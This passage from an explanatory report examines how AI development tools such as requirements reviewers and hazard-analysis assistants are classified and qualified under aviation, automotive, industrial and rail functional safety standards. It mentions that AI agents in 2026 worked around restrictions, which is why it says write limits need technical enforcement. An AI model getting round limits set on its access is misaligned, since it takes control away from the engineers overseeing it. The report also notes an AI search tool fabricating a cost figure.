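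Criterion 2 covers a verification tool whose result the applicant also uses to justify dropping or reducing another verification process, or a development process that might affect the airborne software. In an example from Rapita Systems, engineers test a model instead of checking the code that a qualified generator produces from it. DO-178C relies on several verification "filters", as Pothon calls them, so that one check can catch what another misses. Under Criterion 2, the applicant drops or reduces a filter on the grounds that the tool is thorough enough to replace it, so the tool needs stronger evidence when used on the most critical software. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* lists the qualification levels.

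| | Software level A | Software level B | Software level C | Software level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion 1** | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| **Criterion 2** | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **Criterion 3** | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an applicant used the AI test evaluator on level A software. If the tool only took over reading test results, it would meet criterion 3 and need TQL-5. If the applicant also argued that the tool was good enough that engineers could skip another review, criterion 2 would apply and the tool would need TQL-4.

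Requiring TQL-4 instead of TQL-5 would probably exclude a general-purpose language model. At TQL-5, the applicant describes and tests the functions it needs, while at TQL-4 the tool requirements must describe every function in the tool, which nobody can do for a language model. TQL-4 also requires more detail about the tool's architecture and verification that the tool meets its requirements. According to Pothon, an applicant that lacks the data for TQL-4 can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but then gets credit only for the check the tool performs. The applicant could not use that check to justify dropping other work.

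The requirements drafter fits the criteria less well. A written requirement is not itself part of the airborne software, although an error in it can end up there. The drafter's classification would matter mainly if an applicant proposed to accept the drafts without having engineers verify every requirement, a check DO-178C expects for nearly all software.

Running a second, different tool does not automatically remove the need for qualification either. Pothon explains that using dissimilar tools changes the software process, so the applicant has to apply the criteria to each tool again, based on the new process. The result may be a lower qualification level or no need for qualification.

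### TR 5469: usage levels and technology classes

Unlike the schemes described so far, TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI from other software. It gives an example scheme that classifies AI by how a project uses it and by how well existing methods can show that it has the properties safety requires. The usage levels below are from the Bureau of Indian Standards edition.

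| Level | Use of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where the system function can make automated decisions using AI |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions, for example for diagnostics |
| B1 | Only during development, where "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology is possible" |
| B2 | Only during development, where "no automated decision-making of the function is possible" |
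| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient separation |

The other axis has three technology classes. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that close the gap. In Class III, engineers cannot identify such requirements and methods, and according to TR 5469, no suitable methods are known for this class at levels A1 to C. One product can contain components from several classes. The ordinary program libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

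AI development tools belong in B1 or B2, but it is unclear which because the wording is ambiguous about what makes the automated decision. If "the function" means the product's safety function, the robot cell's requirements drafter belongs in B1 because the finished system stops the arm automatically. Engineers' review of the drafts, however careful, doesn't change this. The test evaluator would also belong in B1 if testing counts as part of developing a function.

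The phrase could instead refer to decisions by the AI tool. The drafter would then be B2 if an engineer has to approve each requirement. The evaluator would be B1 if its verdicts go straight into the test record, and B2 if an engineer confirms each one. This reading fits the purpose of the other schemes better, because the classification would depend on whether anyone can catch the tool's errors. However, the wording of B1 favours the first reading, since it refers to the function that engineers developed, not the tool they used.

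The choice between B1 and B2 has few consequences for now, because TR 5469 gives both the same entry for Class II technology, "appropriate set of requirements", and users must work out what that set is. The technology class matters more. A company that concludes its language model is Class III has no recognised way forward, even if the same model would be TCL1 under ISO 26262 because reviewers catch its errors. The company could try to count that review as one of the additional methods that bring the model into Class II, but TR 5469 does not specify how much review would be enough.

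Some AI tools are also hard to classify. Levels A1 to C cover only models that finish learning during development, so a drafting tool that kept learning from engineers' corrections would fit neither B1 nor B2. Level B is for AI that people use "only during the development" of the system, so an assessor who used a language model to search a finished safety case for gaps would have trouble finding a level for it. The wording of level C might cover this use, but its example, an AI technique that changes the demands on a safety system, concerns equipment rather than assessment.

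### The drafts in progress

ISO and the IEC intend TS 22440 to turn this material into requirements. According to the original proposal, published by BSI, AI was hard for industry to adopt because general functional safety standards did not comprehensively address it. Part 1 will contain the requirements. According to the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, they are for use with the functional safety standard that applies to the product.

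Part 1 has an annex on AI tools. ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, described it in workshop slides from June 2026 as an appendix "about AI Tool Classification and Qualification". The text is not public, so it is unknown whether the annex keeps B1 and B2, adopts something like the TI and TD ratings, or sets rules for how a user should test a language model.

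Public information on timing is also limited. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* shows only that the project was registered on 6 May 2024, and it is probably out of date. The committee-draft vote on the examples in Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and a technical specification normally needs a further ballot. As of early December 2026, no public record showed either part as published, so nobody can yet claim that a tool complies with a finished Annex C.

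The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. An ISO record shows that comments on the second working draft of Part 8, which contains the tool rules, closed on 3 March 2026. A later record of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, listed by the Serbian standards institute, shows that a 12-week ballot on the draft international standard began on 14 October 2026, so it should end around 6 January 2027. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release in 2027, which is still plausible.

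The draft's scope still includes "confidence in the use of software tools", in the same words as the 2018 edition. The scope does not show whether the committee has changed the TI and TD ratings or added anything about AI. For now, car makers still classify tools under the 2018 rules.

### Varying output and changing versions

A compiler normally produces the same code every time it is given the same program and settings, but a language model may give different output for the same input. The model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word from a set of probabilities, and suppliers often make that choice partly random. Always taking the most probable option removes this source of variation, but the output can still change. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes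 tiny rounding differences, which can change the choice between two words with nearly equal probabilities, and everything after that word may then differ.

A tool whose output varies can still be classified by whether an error could reach the product and whether someone would catch it. Qualification, the next step, is harder because passing a test is weaker evidence about the next run. Suppose the test evaluator overlooks a particular kind of late stop in one run out of ten. A validation that presents the case once will miss the problem nine times out of ten. For a compiler, one correct result on a given case would normally be enough to show that it handles that case correctly.

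Engineers can estimate the tool's error rate. If the tool judges 300 independent cases without an error, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate on such cases is below about 1 per cent. This is useful evidence if the cases resemble the project's real tests. But the standards do not set an acceptable error rate for a given ASIL or TQL, so the user has to propose and defend one.

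Researchers are also trying to remove the variation. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) aims to make such an assessment deterministic, drawing on work on the numerical causes of variation. If they succeed, an assessor could rerun a tool and reproduce the result recorded in the safety file, which would make audits much easier. The result could still be wrong, because a fully repeatable model can judge "the arm shall stop within 0.3 seconds" correctly and misjudge the same requirement in different words.

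The lack of a specification may therefore matter more than repeatability. Engineers can test a compiler against the definition of the programming language. No comparable document defines which requirements a language model should draft from a given hazard analysis, so a user who needs evidence that the tool "conforms to its specification" has to write the specification first. That is feasible for a narrow task, such as checking whether a recorded stopping time exceeds a limit, but much harder for "find the missing requirements", where experts may disagree about the answer.

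According to Pothon, the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automation as long as a tool was at least as dependable as the manual process it replaced. Human reviewers vary too, and nobody has a complete specification of how they work. By that standard, a language model whose output varies could still qualify if it did better than the people who currently do the task. To show this, a company would need to measure its people on the same cases, which tool qualification does not usually involve.

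Version changes conflict with the rules more directly. El-Sayed notes that IEC 61508 requires users to qualify each new version of an off-line support tool. In aviation, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) directs applicants to the qualification rules whenever they modify a tool. According to the summary in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), an applicant can reuse an earlier qualification without further work only if the version, the qualification level, the supporting data, the operating environment and the user's requirements for the tool are all the same. If the tool has changed, an impact analysis determines which parts of the qualification the applicant must renew.

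Impact analysis works well when a compiler supplier can say that it changed only one module. But retraining a language model can alter its behaviour on any task, and release notes will not list the requirements it now handles differently, so the safe course is to repeat the whole validation. This can take little human effort when the tool gives verdicts, because a computer can run 300 prepared cases overnight and compare the results with known answers. A drafting tool takes more effort because someone has to read the new drafts. Instructions to the model, its settings and any documents it retrieves can affect the output as much as a new version, so a careful user would put them under the same change control.

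All of this depends on knowing that something has changed. A company can reduce the risk of an unnoticed change by requesting a fixed version of a rented model, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, sometimes during a long project. The company can avoid that problem by using an open-weight model, whose files it can store and run itself. It then has to decide how long to keep using an old model when newer ones make fewer mistakes.

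Qualifying a language model is possible for some narrow tasks and laborious for most others. Under ISO 26262 and DO-178C, a tool needs no qualification if people check its output well enough. This is easier, so companies have a strong incentive to rely on human review, and the safety argument then depends on whether the reviewers catch the tool's errors.

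## Assumptions of use: the conditions for relying on a tool

If a project skips tool qualification because engineers check the tool's output, the tool is acceptable only while they keep checking. That condition is an assumption of use, like the limit of 1.6 metres per second on walking speed in the robot cell. Safety engineers have long written such conditions for components that one company makes and another installs, and can write them for AI tools in much the same way.

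### Components for an unknown system

A supplier of microcontrollers or communication software often doesn't know which vehicle its product will end up in. ISO 26262 calls such a product a "safety element out of context". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German electrical industry association, explains how the supplier and the car maker divide the work. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, develops the component to meet them at a stated ASIL, and lists the conditions the user has to fulfil. The car maker then compares the assumed requirements with those of the actual vehicle and makes sure the project meets every condition. If the requirements don't match or the project can't meet a condition, the component is unsuitable or the car maker has to add safety measures. ZVEI warns that users can easily overlook the effort this takes, such as running tests that the supplier's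 manual prescribes.

Eclipse S-CORE's *SW-platform Assumptions* is a published list of such conditions for an open-source vehicle software platform. Each entry has a status and an integrity level, and makes clear who or what has to meet it. One entry requires the system integrator, the company that builds the platform into a product, to check whether the platform's tests are correct and complete, and to add more where needed. The project supplies its integration tests for demonstration only, so an integrator that only ran them and saw them pass would not have met the assumption.

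IEC 61508 puts these conditions in a safety manual. In Part 3, the annex on safety manuals for software is normative (IEC, 2010), so a supplier has to follow it to claim compliance. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a product with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with IEC 61508, because the standard requires the manual but not a certificate. A software supplier can't foresee every safety function that will use its product, so it designs around assumptions, and the designer of the final system has to know those assumptions.

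Rail has the most detailed rules on wording these conditions, which it calls "safety-related application conditions". The 2018 edition of EN 50129, as published by the Dutch standards body NEN (2018), requires each condition to have a unique identifier and a specified receiver, such as the operator or the maintainer. The receiver must be able to understand the text without other documents, and an auditor must be able to check it. The supplier must also link each condition to at least one hazard. If it can't find one, either the condition isn't a safety condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. CENELEC's *EN 50129 Railway Application* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026. The draft circulated by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2025) kept a clause on managing these conditions, so the new edition probably keeps the approach.

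These rules all concern parts of the product, but the standards have similar rules for tools. CASS (2024), a British scheme for assessing compliance with IEC 61508, gives software assessors a checklist. For each T2 or T3 tool, they look for documentation of its behaviour and any constraints on its use, and for safeguards against its likely failures, such as restricting its functions or checking its output.

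EN 50129 is stricter about output checks when a tool's errors could lead directly to a dangerous fault. A project that relies on such checks has to show that they can detect the types of error the tool might make. Comparing stopping times with the calculation would therefore not be enough for the requirements drafter, because the comparison cannot reveal missing requirements.

### From the supplier to the assessor

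Suppose an AI tool reviews the robot cell's safety requirements and flags the ones it classifies as defective. One of its assumptions of use is that a person reads every requirement, including those the tool did not flag.

The supplier has to state this assumption, but it isn't always obvious who the supplier is. A company that rents out a general-purpose language model is unlikely to write a safety manual for reviewing robot requirements. Whoever builds the reviewing tool around the model then has to state the assumption, and that may be a department of the company that will use the tool. Following the rail rules, that department would also state the hazard: if nobody reads the unflagged requirements, a wrong stopping time could go unnoticed and the arm could hit a worker.

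AI can make this step look finished when it isn't. According to the ELISA Project's recap of its June 2026 workshop, a concern raised in one session was that people can now quickly generate a plausible 20- or 30-page safety manual that may not cover the right assumptions. A missing assumption, like a hazard missing from a hazard list, leaves the reader no entry to check.

Before accepting the assumption, the user should work out whether the project can meet it. If there are 1,000 requirements and each takes five minutes to read, one engineer needs about 83 hours, or two working weeks. If the schedule doesn't allow for that, the user should choose another safeguard or do without the tool. A vendor can help by supplying an analysis or test cases, but ZVEI notes that the user remains responsible for using the tool suitably.

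The person who accepts an assumption often isn't the one who has to implement it. A tools manager might approve the reviewer, while the head of the requirements team has to set aside the two weeks and a database administrator has to block approval of any requirement that lacks a reader's verdict. EN 50129 lists conditions "erroneously considered as applied but not actually implemented" among the problems that projects should avoid. Naming a receiver for each condition makes this less likely, because a particular person or team has to answer for it.

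Finally, the assessor checks how the project has dealt with the conditions. For reused software without a long enough operating history, the CASS checklist calls for evidence that the project respects the assumptions in the safety manual. In rail, the safety case must show that the project has either fulfilled each inherited condition or passed it on to the next user. The robot cell's maker could pass on the limit on walking speed, because only the factory can control how fast its workers walk. It couldn't pass on the duty to read the requirements and would have to fulfil it before delivery, because the factory is in no position to review them.

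Records alone are weak evidence that someone read 1,000 requirements, because an approval takes one click. Under EN 50129, the independent assessor can choose other methods, including interviews and audits. The assessor could ask a reviewer to explain why a particular unflagged requirement was acceptable, or sit in on a review session.

### What to specify for an AI tool

The assumptions for an AI tool fall into five groups. The following wording is an example for the robot cell's reviewing tool.

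| Subject | Sample wording | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "The project shall submit only software safety requirements in English, exported from the approved database with their links to hazards." | Compare the tool's input log with the database |
| Version | "The project shall use the approved versions of the model, instructions and settings, and repeat the acceptance test before changing any of them." | Compare the versions recorded with each result against the approved list |
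| Authority to change work products | "The tool's account shall have read-only access to the requirements database." | Try to edit a requirement from that account |
| Human review | "A competent engineer who did not write the requirement shall read it before approval, whether or not the tool flagged it." | Interview reviewers about a sample of unflagged requirements |
| Weight as evidence | "The safety case shall not use the tool's result as the only evidence that a requirement is adequate." | Remove the tool's results from the safety case and see whether any claim has no evidence left |

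An assessor can observe whether each of these conditions is met. A condition such as "Users shall review the output as appropriate" would fail the rail rules, because nobody could tell from an audit whether the project had complied.

The input condition matters because a test of the tool supports only the kind of use it covered. If the developers tested the reviewer only on requirements with links to hazards, its results on requirements without those links are unknown. The version condition extends existing practice, since CASS already expects projects to keep every tool that creates or tests safety software under configuration management, which means recording and controlling its versions.

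The condition on evidence is close to a position that several speakers took at the June workshop. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), of the software company Wind River, questions whether an AI tool can qualify for certification credit without human involvement, given that its results are probabilistic, and concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. The ELISA Project's recap adds that developers should not claim credit for AI output until then.

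"A human in the loop" is too vague to serve as an assumption of use. It could describe an engineer who reads every requirement or one who glances at a list of flags.

### NVIDIA's requirements reviewer

The chip maker NVIDIA has published a more specific set of conditions. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes an AI tool that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. The tool checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down into smaller ones. It cannot edit them; it reports its findings, and a person decides what to do about them. Engineers can cite the findings as supporting evidence of quality, but must never use them as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

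The tool works in eight phases. Five are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Two combine deterministic processing with a language model, and the model dominates only the phase after them, which analyses the requirements. Di Miscio and Saracino use this breakdown to trace four kinds of error: malformed input, malformed output, false alarms and missed defects. Ordinary software can catch many malformed files, including some in which corruption has turned a "fail" into a "pass". A missed defect is harder to catch because the tool's report looks the same as it would for a sound requirement.

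NVIDIA therefore tunes the tool for high recall, so that it flags as many real defects as possible, even if this causes more false alarms. Di Miscio and Saracino argue that an unnecessary second look at a requirement takes little effort, while a missed defect may surface late in development and affect safety. This makes sense as long as the false alarms are few enough for engineers to take each one seriously.

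The company expects the tool to be classified as TCL1 under ISO 26262, which would mean that it needs no qualification. The company rates the tool's impact as TI2 because the tool could mask an error in a safety requirement, even though it can't edit the requirement itself. It rates confidence in error detection as high (TD1). Together, these ratings give TCL1, but with TD2 or TD3 the tool would need qualification.

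The low rating therefore depends on the surrounding checks. NVIDIA bases TD1 on the tool's design, checks on its input and output, workflow rules, and later development activities. If a team drops some of those checks, the tool could need qualification even if its code hasn't changed.

In ZVEI's examples, a tool's rating depends heavily on the other checks in place. A code generator is rated TCL3 if nobody checks the code, and TCL1 if engineers fully verify it through tests, reviews and static analysis. A static analysis tool that misses errors is rated TCL3 when no other test covers that kind of error.

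NVIDIA's reviewer resembles the static analysis tool more than the code generator. Faulty code from a generator usually fails a test that engineers wrote from the requirements. But if a requirements reviewer misses a mistake, programmers may implement the faulty requirement correctly, and a test based on it will pass. For example, if the robot cell's requirements allow 0.5 seconds for a stop that should take at most 0.3, an arm that stops in 0.4 seconds passes. Later activities can still catch the mistake, but mainly those that check more than whether the system meets its requirements, such as validating the finished system. A company that relies on later activities for TD1 should be able to say which of them would catch which defects.

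### Whether people can review everything

Di Miscio and Saracino also argue that compliance requires automation because manual review cannot keep up. They estimate that thousands of artifacts (requirements and other work products) produce tens of millions of pairs to compare, which would take tens of thousands of engineering days by hand.

A set of 5,000 requirements contains about 12.5 million pairs, and any pair could contain a contradiction. For example, one requirement might require a robot arm to hold its position after a fault, while another, written months later by a different team, requires it to retract. No team will compare every pair by hand, so a tool that does this adds a check that did not exist before.

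But the argument is much weaker for reading each requirement once. At five minutes each, 5,000 requirements would take about 52 eight-hour days, which is a lot of work but feasible, and far less than tens of thousands of days. A project could therefore have people read every requirement while the tool checks for contradictions between them.

Under that arrangement, the tool will still miss some contradictions, and people will rarely catch them because there are too many pairs to compare by hand. This makes it harder to justify TD1 for contradictions on the basis of human review. The project is still no worse off than it was without the tool, provided nobody cancels another check because the tool found nothing. NVIDIA's rule against using the tool's output as sole evidence protects against this.

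### What 100 defects show about the review condition

The published classification does not include a miss rate, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requirements are defective. The tool misses 20 per cent of the defective requirements, and a person who reads everything without the tool misses 30 per cent. The tool also wrongly flags 90 sound requirements.

| Who reads what | Requirements a person reads | Defects that remain |
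|---|---|---|
| A person reads everything, without the tool | 1,000 | 30 |
| A person reads only what the tool flagged | 170 | At least 20 |
| A person reads everything, with the tool's flags | 1,000 | About 6, if misses are independent |

A person who reads only the flagged requirements cannot find the 20 defects that the tool missed. If the person also dismisses 10 of the 80 correct flags as false alarms, 30 defects remain, the same number as without the tool.

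If the person reads everything, they can also find the 20 defects that the tool missed. They overlook 30 per cent of those, which leaves 6 undetected. This calculation assumes that the person acts on every correct flag and is no more likely to miss a defect that the tool missed than any other defect. If the person and the tool tend to miss the same defects, more than 6 will go undetected, up to all 20.

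A company could reasonably want a reviewer to read only the flags. In this example, that takes about a sixth of the reading and leaves fewer defects than an unaided person would, provided that the reviewer dismisses fewer than 10 correct flags. But the company would be relying on the tool to decide which requirements no human needs to read, and it should classify the tool accordingly.

The difference affects the TD rating. When the person reads everything, the review catches 14 of the tool's 20 misses, and the company would have to defend 70 per cent as "high confidence". When the person reads only the flags, the review catches none of the 20, so it provides no support for TD1 on missed defects, and the rating depends entirely on later steps in development.

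The classification therefore conflicts with the business case. Most of the labour saving comes from leaving 830 requirements unread, but using the tool without qualification is justified only if someone reads them. To get the saving, a company can try to qualify the tool, which would mean measuring its miss rate and arguing that the rate is acceptable. Otherwise, it can keep the full review and use the tool to find more defects rather than to save time.

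### How assumptions fail

An assumption that is true when the project accepts it can later become false without anyone deciding to change it. For equipment in service, EN 50129 requires the maintenance plan to cover what people need to monitor to keep the original assumptions valid. AI tools need similar monitoring during development.

A silent model update breaks the version condition. For ready-made equipment, EN 50129 requires a strategy for handling product changes and gives disabling automatic updates as an example. A customer that rents a model over the internet may be unable to disable them. Suppose an update raises the reviewer's miss rate from 20 to 40 per cent. In the example above, the number of remaining defects would rise from about 6 to 12 if the person reads everything, and from at least 20 to at least 40 if the person reads only the flags. The reports would look much the same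 but contain fewer flags, which a team might mistake for an improvement in its requirements.

Running the tool regularly on a fixed set of known defects would reveal the change if the set were large enough. With 10 defects, the expected number of misses rises from 2 to 4, but the old version would also miss 4 or more about one time in eight. With 100 defects, the expected number rises from 20 to 40, and the old version would almost never miss that many.

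An engineer who finds the reviewer helpful for software requirements might try it on a hazard analysis or on a supplier's requirements in German, which breaks the input condition. The tool will probably return fluent findings in both cases, and they won't show that the acceptance test never covered such documents. The simplest safeguard is to have the software around the model reject anything that doesn't come from the approved database.

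Wider use can also be company policy. Di Miscio and Saracino want to extend the review method to other work products, and later to have AI generate work products too, with AI reviewers checking the output and people overseeing both. They sensibly recommend waiting until the reviewers have proved reliable, but generating work products with AI would still change the reviewers' conditions of use. A reviewer that catches 80 per cent of the defects in requirements written by people may catch a different share in requirements written by a language model. The company would need to test and classify the reviewer again for that use.

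Instructions alone are not enough to limit what an AI tool may change. Incidents in 2026 showed AI agents working around restrictions, so these limits need technical enforcement. For example, a tool that reviews requirements but must not edit them should run under an account without write access, rather than rely on a prompt telling it not to edit. The restriction has to cover every route to the database, including any script the tool can run under an engineer's login.

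Skipped review is the hardest failure to prevent by technical means. A database can block approval of a requirement until someone enters a verdict, but it can't detect whether that person read the requirement, so the approval records can look the same either way. Deadlines encourage people to skim, and so does a tool that is usually right. Suppose the reviewers read everything for half of the 1,000 requirements, then fall behind and look only at the tool's flags for the rest. If the defects are spread evenly, about 3 remain in the first half and at least 10 in the second, for a total of at least 13 instead of the 6 that would remain after a full review.

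Even people who work on this problem can miss a wrong AI output at first. According to the ELISA Project, a speaker on AI-assisted code analysis at the June workshop told the audience to disregard a cost comparison that an AI search tool had produced during preparation of the slides, because the figure turned out to be fabricated.

A project can test whether reviewers are reading carefully by planting known defects among the requirements that the tool did not flag. It would count how many the reviewers find, then remove the rest before anyone builds from the requirements. If reviewers find 14 out of 20, the project has some evidence for the 70 per cent in the example. If they find 2, it should stop claiming TD1 on the basis of their review.

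## AI tools that identify hazards and write safety requirements

A project can plant defects in requirements only if the requirements already exist and someone knows what they should contain. At the start of development, engineers have not yet written any requirements and still have to work out how the system could hurt someone. AI tools now help them by drafting hazard lists, rating the risks and writing the first safety requirements.

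### From a system description to requirements

Most of these tools follow the order of a manual hazard analysis. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes one called AS-PHALT, which would suit the robot cell. The engineer first describes the system briefly as an arm, three ceiling cameras, workers on foot and driverless carts. The tool expands this into a list of what the system should do, which the engineer corrects before continuing. A wrong assumption left in the list, such as that the arm is caged, would distort the rest of the analysis.

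The tool then proposes hazards in a fixed format, using hazard categories from the standards, and engineers remove duplicates and irrelevant entries. Fraunhofer IKS presents a related tool in a conference abstract with almost the same title. This tool also retrieves safety knowledge from stored documents and adds it to the model's instructions. The model first drafts a hypothetical answer, and the tool then searches the documents for passages that resemble the draft.

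The next step is to rate the risks. AS-PHALT proposes values for severity, frequency of exposure, probability of occurrence and the chance of avoiding harm, then calculates a safety integrity level from them. Some other tools go on to write safety goals, which state what must not happen, and requirements, which state what the system must do about it.

A reviewer needs to know where each entry came from. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that shows this, with an infusion pump as the example. The model generates a possible hazard, that a late alarm for a blocked line could leave a patient with too little of a drug. The record links this hazard to the alarm-timing requirement, an earlier failure analysis, a test and a complaint. It also lists the assumption that staff rely on the alarm, and marks the entry as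 a possible duplicate of an existing one. The proposal has no test results yet.

Fraunhofer IKS tried its tools on a small case in which people and machines work together. The structured workflow identified hazards better than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert time than a traditional workshop, but its list was less complete than one from experts alone. The abstract gives no figures for these comparisons.

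### An example output for the robot cell

The following output is invented, but its format is typical. The ratings use the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, which combines severity (S1 or S2), exposure (F1 or F2) and the possibility of avoiding harm (P1 or P2) into a required performance level from a to e.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | The arm hits a worker who walks into its reach | The arm pins a worker against a parked cart |
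| Severity | S1, slight injury | S1, slight injury |
| Exposure | F2, frequent | F2, frequent |
| Avoidance | P1, possible | P1, possible |
| Required level | b | b |
| Safety goal | The arm must not hit a person forcefully | The arm must not trap a person |
| Requirement | "The arm shall stop within 0.5 seconds of detecting a person, as ISO 13849-1 requires." | "The arm shall stop when a person is between the arm and a cart." |

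The severity in the second entry is wrong. An arm that pins someone against a cart can crush them, which makes the severity S2 and raises the required level to d, or to e if the cart blocks the worker's way out. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a tenth of the limit for level b. Both entries rely on the same cameras and stop, so the whole safety function would have to meet the higher level.

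ISO 13849-1 sets no stopping time for robot arms, so the half-second limit in the first requirement is invented. It might still be acceptable, but someone has to derive it from the layout. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, and the arm is moving too.

The output also omits a hazard, and unlike the other two errors, this omission leaves no entry to check. If the arm stops abruptly for a worker while carrying a heavy part, the part could fly out of the gripper towards the worker.

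### SAFARI: describing hazards and rating them

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the individual steps. Its benchmark contains 3,000 anonymised cases from industrial automotive projects. Certified functional safety engineers had analysed the cases in workshops, and two engineers then reviewed each one. The two reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

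Every case involves the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force or torque that nobody intended. The circumstances vary, including the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, other road users, speeds and distances. The models had two tasks:

- **Hazard analysis:** describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk.
- **Risk assessment:** rate exposure, severity and controllability, derive the ASIL, write a safety goal and estimate how quickly the system must react to a fault.

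Controllability is how well the driver or others can avoid the harm. A table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an ASIL, and adding the ratings gives the same result. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, with higher numbers being worse. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. A spreadsheet can work out the ASIL from the ratings, but choosing the ratings takes judgement.

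Wu and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers. Each model received three similar solved cases with every question. In half of the 18 configurations, the model also had to write out its reasoning before answering.

Another model scored the written answers by comparing them with the engineers' text. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95. The team scored the ratings with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false positives within each class and then averages the classes, so a rare high-risk class counts as much as a common low-risk one.

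| Output | Best model score (0 to 1) | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1.000 | Not tested |
| Hazardous event, including its causes and context | 0.200 | Not tested |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models write plausible hazard descriptions but rate risks poorly. Their scores support the claim about risk ratings better than the claim about descriptions. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but this is the easiest part of the description. The best score for the hazardous event itself corresponds to about 1.8 on the judge's scale of 1 to 5.

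One of the published errors suggests that this score may be too harsh. The engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's description had a straight urban road and left out the slope and the distance. The distance was in the scenario and affects how easily the driver can react. But the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it does not mention a slope, so the model may not have had that information.

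GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for ASIL but chose the right ASIL in only 41.5 per cent of cases. The simple rules in the table, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, beat 12 of the 18 configurations on severity and 13 on controllability.

Many of the errors came from controllability ratings. In one case, a car travelling at 40 km/h is slowing down as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. At that speed the car needs about three seconds to cover the distance. The engineers judged that the driver could usually avoid a collision, so they rated controllability as 1, which gave ASIL B. The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but rated controllability as 3, which gave ASIL D.

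Overrating a risk mainly costs money, but rating it as QM can remove the safety requirements altogether. Models that answered directly gave a QM rating to 14.9 per cent of the cases the engineers had rated A, B or C. The figure rose to 41.0 per cent when the models had to write out their reasoning first. For cases rated ASIL C, the highest level in the dataset, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent.

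Accuracy alone can hide this problem because the labels are skewed towards QM. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy in choosing the ASIL rose from 38.7 to 44.6 per cent, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202, so a company that compared only accuracy would have picked the worse setting.

Better retrieval might improve the ratings. In *Evaluating LLM prompting strategies for industrial functional safety risk assessment* (2025), Iyenghar found that giving a model retrieved documents raised its accuracy on machinery risk from 24.2 to 75.8 per cent. The models in SAFARI had retrieved examples too but still did badly, so the benefit probably depends on what the tool retrieves and how closely it matches the case. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests. For now, it is sensible to let engineers set the three ratings and have ordinary software look up the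 ASIL.

Each SAFARI case gives the model the malfunction and the resulting vehicle-level hazard, and the model only has to describe and rate what follows. SAFARI therefore does not test whether a model can find an unknown hazard. In the robot cell, the equivalent would be telling the tool that a part can fly out of the gripper and asking how bad that would be.

### A tool that applies STPA to itself

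System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives analysts a systematic way to look for hazards that are not on anyone's list. They name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of what controls what. For each command in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe. The robot cell's stop command gives four questions:

- **Not given:** could someone get hurt because the arm receives no stop command?
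- **Given:** could the stop itself hurt someone?
- **Wrong time or order:** could the command come too late?
- **Wrong duration:** could the stop end while a worker is still within reach?

Asking the second question could reveal that the part could fly out of the gripper. Such "unsafe control actions" can arise even when every component works as designed.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses ordinary software to make a model answer all four questions about every command. The model first proposes the losses, hazards and control diagram. The software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and question, and the model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies.

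The tool then runs eight automatic checks for vague language, passive voice, overconfident claims, unverified standards, missing confidence levels, missing limitations, sensitive data and broken links between items. If a check finds an error, the tool blocks the PDF and email versions until someone fixes the error or records a reason for overriding the block. The standards check is meant to catch citations of standards that don't exist, so it may miss the invented stopping time in the robot example, which cites a real standard.

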